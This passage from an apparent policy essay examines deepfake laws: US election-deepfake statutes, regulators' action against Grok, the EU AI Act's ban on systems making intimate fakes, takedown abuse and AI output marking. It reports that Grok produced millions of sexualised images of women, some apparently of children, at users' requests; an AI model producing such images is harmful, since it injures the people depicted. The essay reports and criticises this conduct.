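Such a right would give the person in the clip a claim that they lack under ordinary copyright. The claim would rest on their face and voice, so it wouldn't matter whether the user was the clip's author. But a Danish right applies only in Denmark. It would give a Danish victim a clear basis for asking a large platform to block the clip there, but it would help much less with a copy on a foreign site that ignores Danish courts.

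In the United States, free speech is a further obstacle. Addicting Info reports that thirty states had laws on election deepfakes by May 2026, most of which require a disclaimer on deceptive political media for a set period before an election. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September, federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds. Laws about sexual images are more likely to survive because they restrict a narrow kind of material that obviously harms a particular person. A ban on misleading clips of politicians comes much closer to restricting political speech, which the Constitution protects most strongly.

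### Regulators and Grok

When X users began asking Grok to undress women in January 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months, so regulators had to use other powers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total works out to about 190 images a minute, far too many for victims to report one at a time.

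Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X tightened its limits on Grok the same day, which suggests that official pressure mattered.

After India's government complained at the start of the month, X blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian press reports. That is about one blocked post for every 860 of the estimated three million images. The two figures cover different places and periods, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows how little removing individual posts can achieve while the tool is still making new ones.

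The investigations also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover every kind of chatbot. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, pointed out that this law mainly concerns how such material spreads on platforms. National laws on sexual deepfakes differed widely across the EU.

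A civil court could act more directly against the tool. In March 2026, a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from making non-consensual nude images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The order applied to the company that ran the model, so victims did not have to track down anonymous users.

### Europe's ban on systems that make intimate fakes

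The EU then changed the AI Act to regulate the systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to supply an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the maximum is again the lower amount.

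The rule also covers general-purpose systems such as Grok. A company breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without making significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must account for predictable misuse, and the company must correct misuse that people report. A single image that gets past a good filter therefore doesn't make the system illegal.

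The ban covers pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity. The European Union explicitly left out realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if those parts aren't visible. Many of the images in the Grok scandal that prompted the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a service could produce a large share of them without breaking this rule. Other laws, including those on data protection and harassment, may still apply.

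It also seems to leave out most individual users. The ban on using a system applies to deployers, and the AI Act exempts people acting purely privately. A person who makes a sexual fake of a classmate would then fall under national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to make sharing such fakes a crime by June 2027, at least where the sharing is likely to cause serious harm.

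Proving consent may be a problem in practice. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes Semenzin, a critic of the rule, who argued that the person making or sharing an image should have to prove that they had consent. Otherwise, the victim has to prove that they did not consent while the image spreads. The regulation partly addresses this for tools designed to make intimate images, because their safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. It helps much less when somebody makes the image at home and posts it elsewhere.

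If the 20-second clip were explicit, the ban would encourage the AI service to refuse the request, which is better for the person shown than any right to have the clip removed later. But the ban doesn't erase copies of a clip that already exists, so the victim still needs a takedown rule.

### Offenders nobody can reach

Criminal charges and lawsuits for damages need a defendant, but the user with the clip may be using a false name and living in another country. A court order has little effect if nobody can deliver it. The most practical rules therefore apply to companies that courts can reach. The 48-hour rule, for example, works against a large American platform even if the uploader is anonymous.

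Small foreign websites are harder to regulate. Some of their operators make money from intimate fakes and have no intention of obeying an American or European regulator. But the sites still depend on other companies for payments, web addresses and visitors, which gives authorities some leverage. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, the city attorney's office said.

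This result is encouraging, though some of the operators could return under new names. An undressing site needs to be easy to find because most of its customers lack technical skill, so it loses some of them every time it moves. The same pressure works less well on a private group that shares an open-weight model, because the group needs neither advertising nor payments.

The marking laws have the same limit. The EU rule applies to foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, but the European Commission accepts that unforeseeable or unauthorised use alone shouldn't bring a foreign company under the rule. A user who wants an unmarked clip can look for a service that doesn't sell to Europeans or one that ignores the law.

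### Wrongful removal

People can also use takedown rules against lawful material. A politician might claim that an embarrassing video is an intimate fake, or a company might make the same claim about a critic's post. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the TAKE IT DOWN Act himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Civil-liberties groups, including EFF, cited his remark as a sign of how people might abuse the law.

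The Act gives sites strong reasons to remove material before checking whether a request is valid. It protects them from liability for good-faith removals, even of lawful material, but leaves them open to FTC penalties if they wrongly keep material up. It has no procedure for uploaders to object and no specific penalty for a false request.

Suppose a site receives 10,000 removal requests a week and 5% of them are false. If employees spend ten minutes on each, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours a week, which is the work of 42 full-time employees. If the site removes everything automatically, it avoids that expense but deletes 500 lawful posts a week. These numbers are invented, but the incentive to remove posts without checking doesn't depend on them.

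The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, which are usually easy to recognise, so a site that employs reviewers can quickly reject a request to remove a video of a council meeting. A general likeness right would be harder to apply, because nobody can tell at a glance whether a clip of a politician is satire, deception or a genuine recording. It would therefore need a better appeals process than the Act has.

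A shorter deadline increases this risk. India's two-hour limit helps victims, but it leaves a site almost no time to ask the uploader anything. A site could reduce the damage by hiding a disputed post immediately and restoring it quickly if the complaint is false. If the post is a private intimate clip, mistakenly removing it for a day does the uploader little harm compared with the harm a mistaken refusal does to the victim. A one-day removal does more harm when the post is a news report published the day before an election.

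### Objections to mandatory marking

Mandatory marking affects far more lawful users than takedown rules do because it covers everything a system produces. Masnick mainly objects that the EU wrote its rule for a threat that never really materialised. He thinks people have recognised most AI-altered material as such, and that the more common problem is someone dismissing a genuine video as a deepfake.

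He seems to be wrong about the size of the threat, at least for sexual images. The Grok episode alone did serious harm on a large scale. But it does little to justify the marking rule. Grok posted many of the images publicly under its own name, so viewers already knew that AI had made them, and that knowledge didn't help the women shown. Limiting what the tool would make did help them. The case for marks has to rest on fraud, false news and impersonation, where knowing that a clip is synthetic changes what people do.

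For those harms, Masnick's objection is strongest against marks in text. Unlike a false video, which can seem to prove that an event happened, a written lie proves nothing, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People could also write plenty of lies before AI. The Act slightly weakens the objection by exempting AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's material.

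Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, makes almost the opposite criticism, that the marks tell ordinary people too little. Even if a provider fully complies with Article 50, a friend who receives a picture in a group chat learns nothing from its mark. The Act also requires deployers to label deepfakes visibly, but this duty doesn't apply to private users, who are the people most likely to post in a group chat. Ball's criticism therefore holds for the 20-second clip unless the messaging app checks for the mark and displays a notice.

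Europe could close this gap by requiring platforms to show the marks they find, as California will from January. This would burden honest users very little, because the mark is already in the file. Extending the disclosure duty to every private joke would be much more intrusive and almost impossible to enforce.

Rules that allow exceptions can create privacy risks. China lets a service supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep records of the request for at least six months. The arrangement suits a film company that wants a clean picture, and it discourages some abuse. But a satirist who asks for an unmarked image leaves a record with a company that the authorities can question.
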